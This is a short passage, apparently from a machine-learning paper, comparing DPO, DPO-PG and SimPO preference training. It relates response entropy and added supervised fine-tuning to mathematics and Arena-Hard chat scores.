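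DPO-PG differs from DPO in more than entropy. It drops the weights that make DPO concentrate on wrongly ranked pairs, so it is close to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Adding supervised fine-tuning to SimPO likewise improved mathematics and weakened chat performance. Among the DPO runs, higher entropy was not associated with better chat performance. For Mistral trained on another dataset, Magpie-G27, the run with the highest entropy estimate (651 nats) had the lowest Arena-Hard score of the four runs (25.4%).
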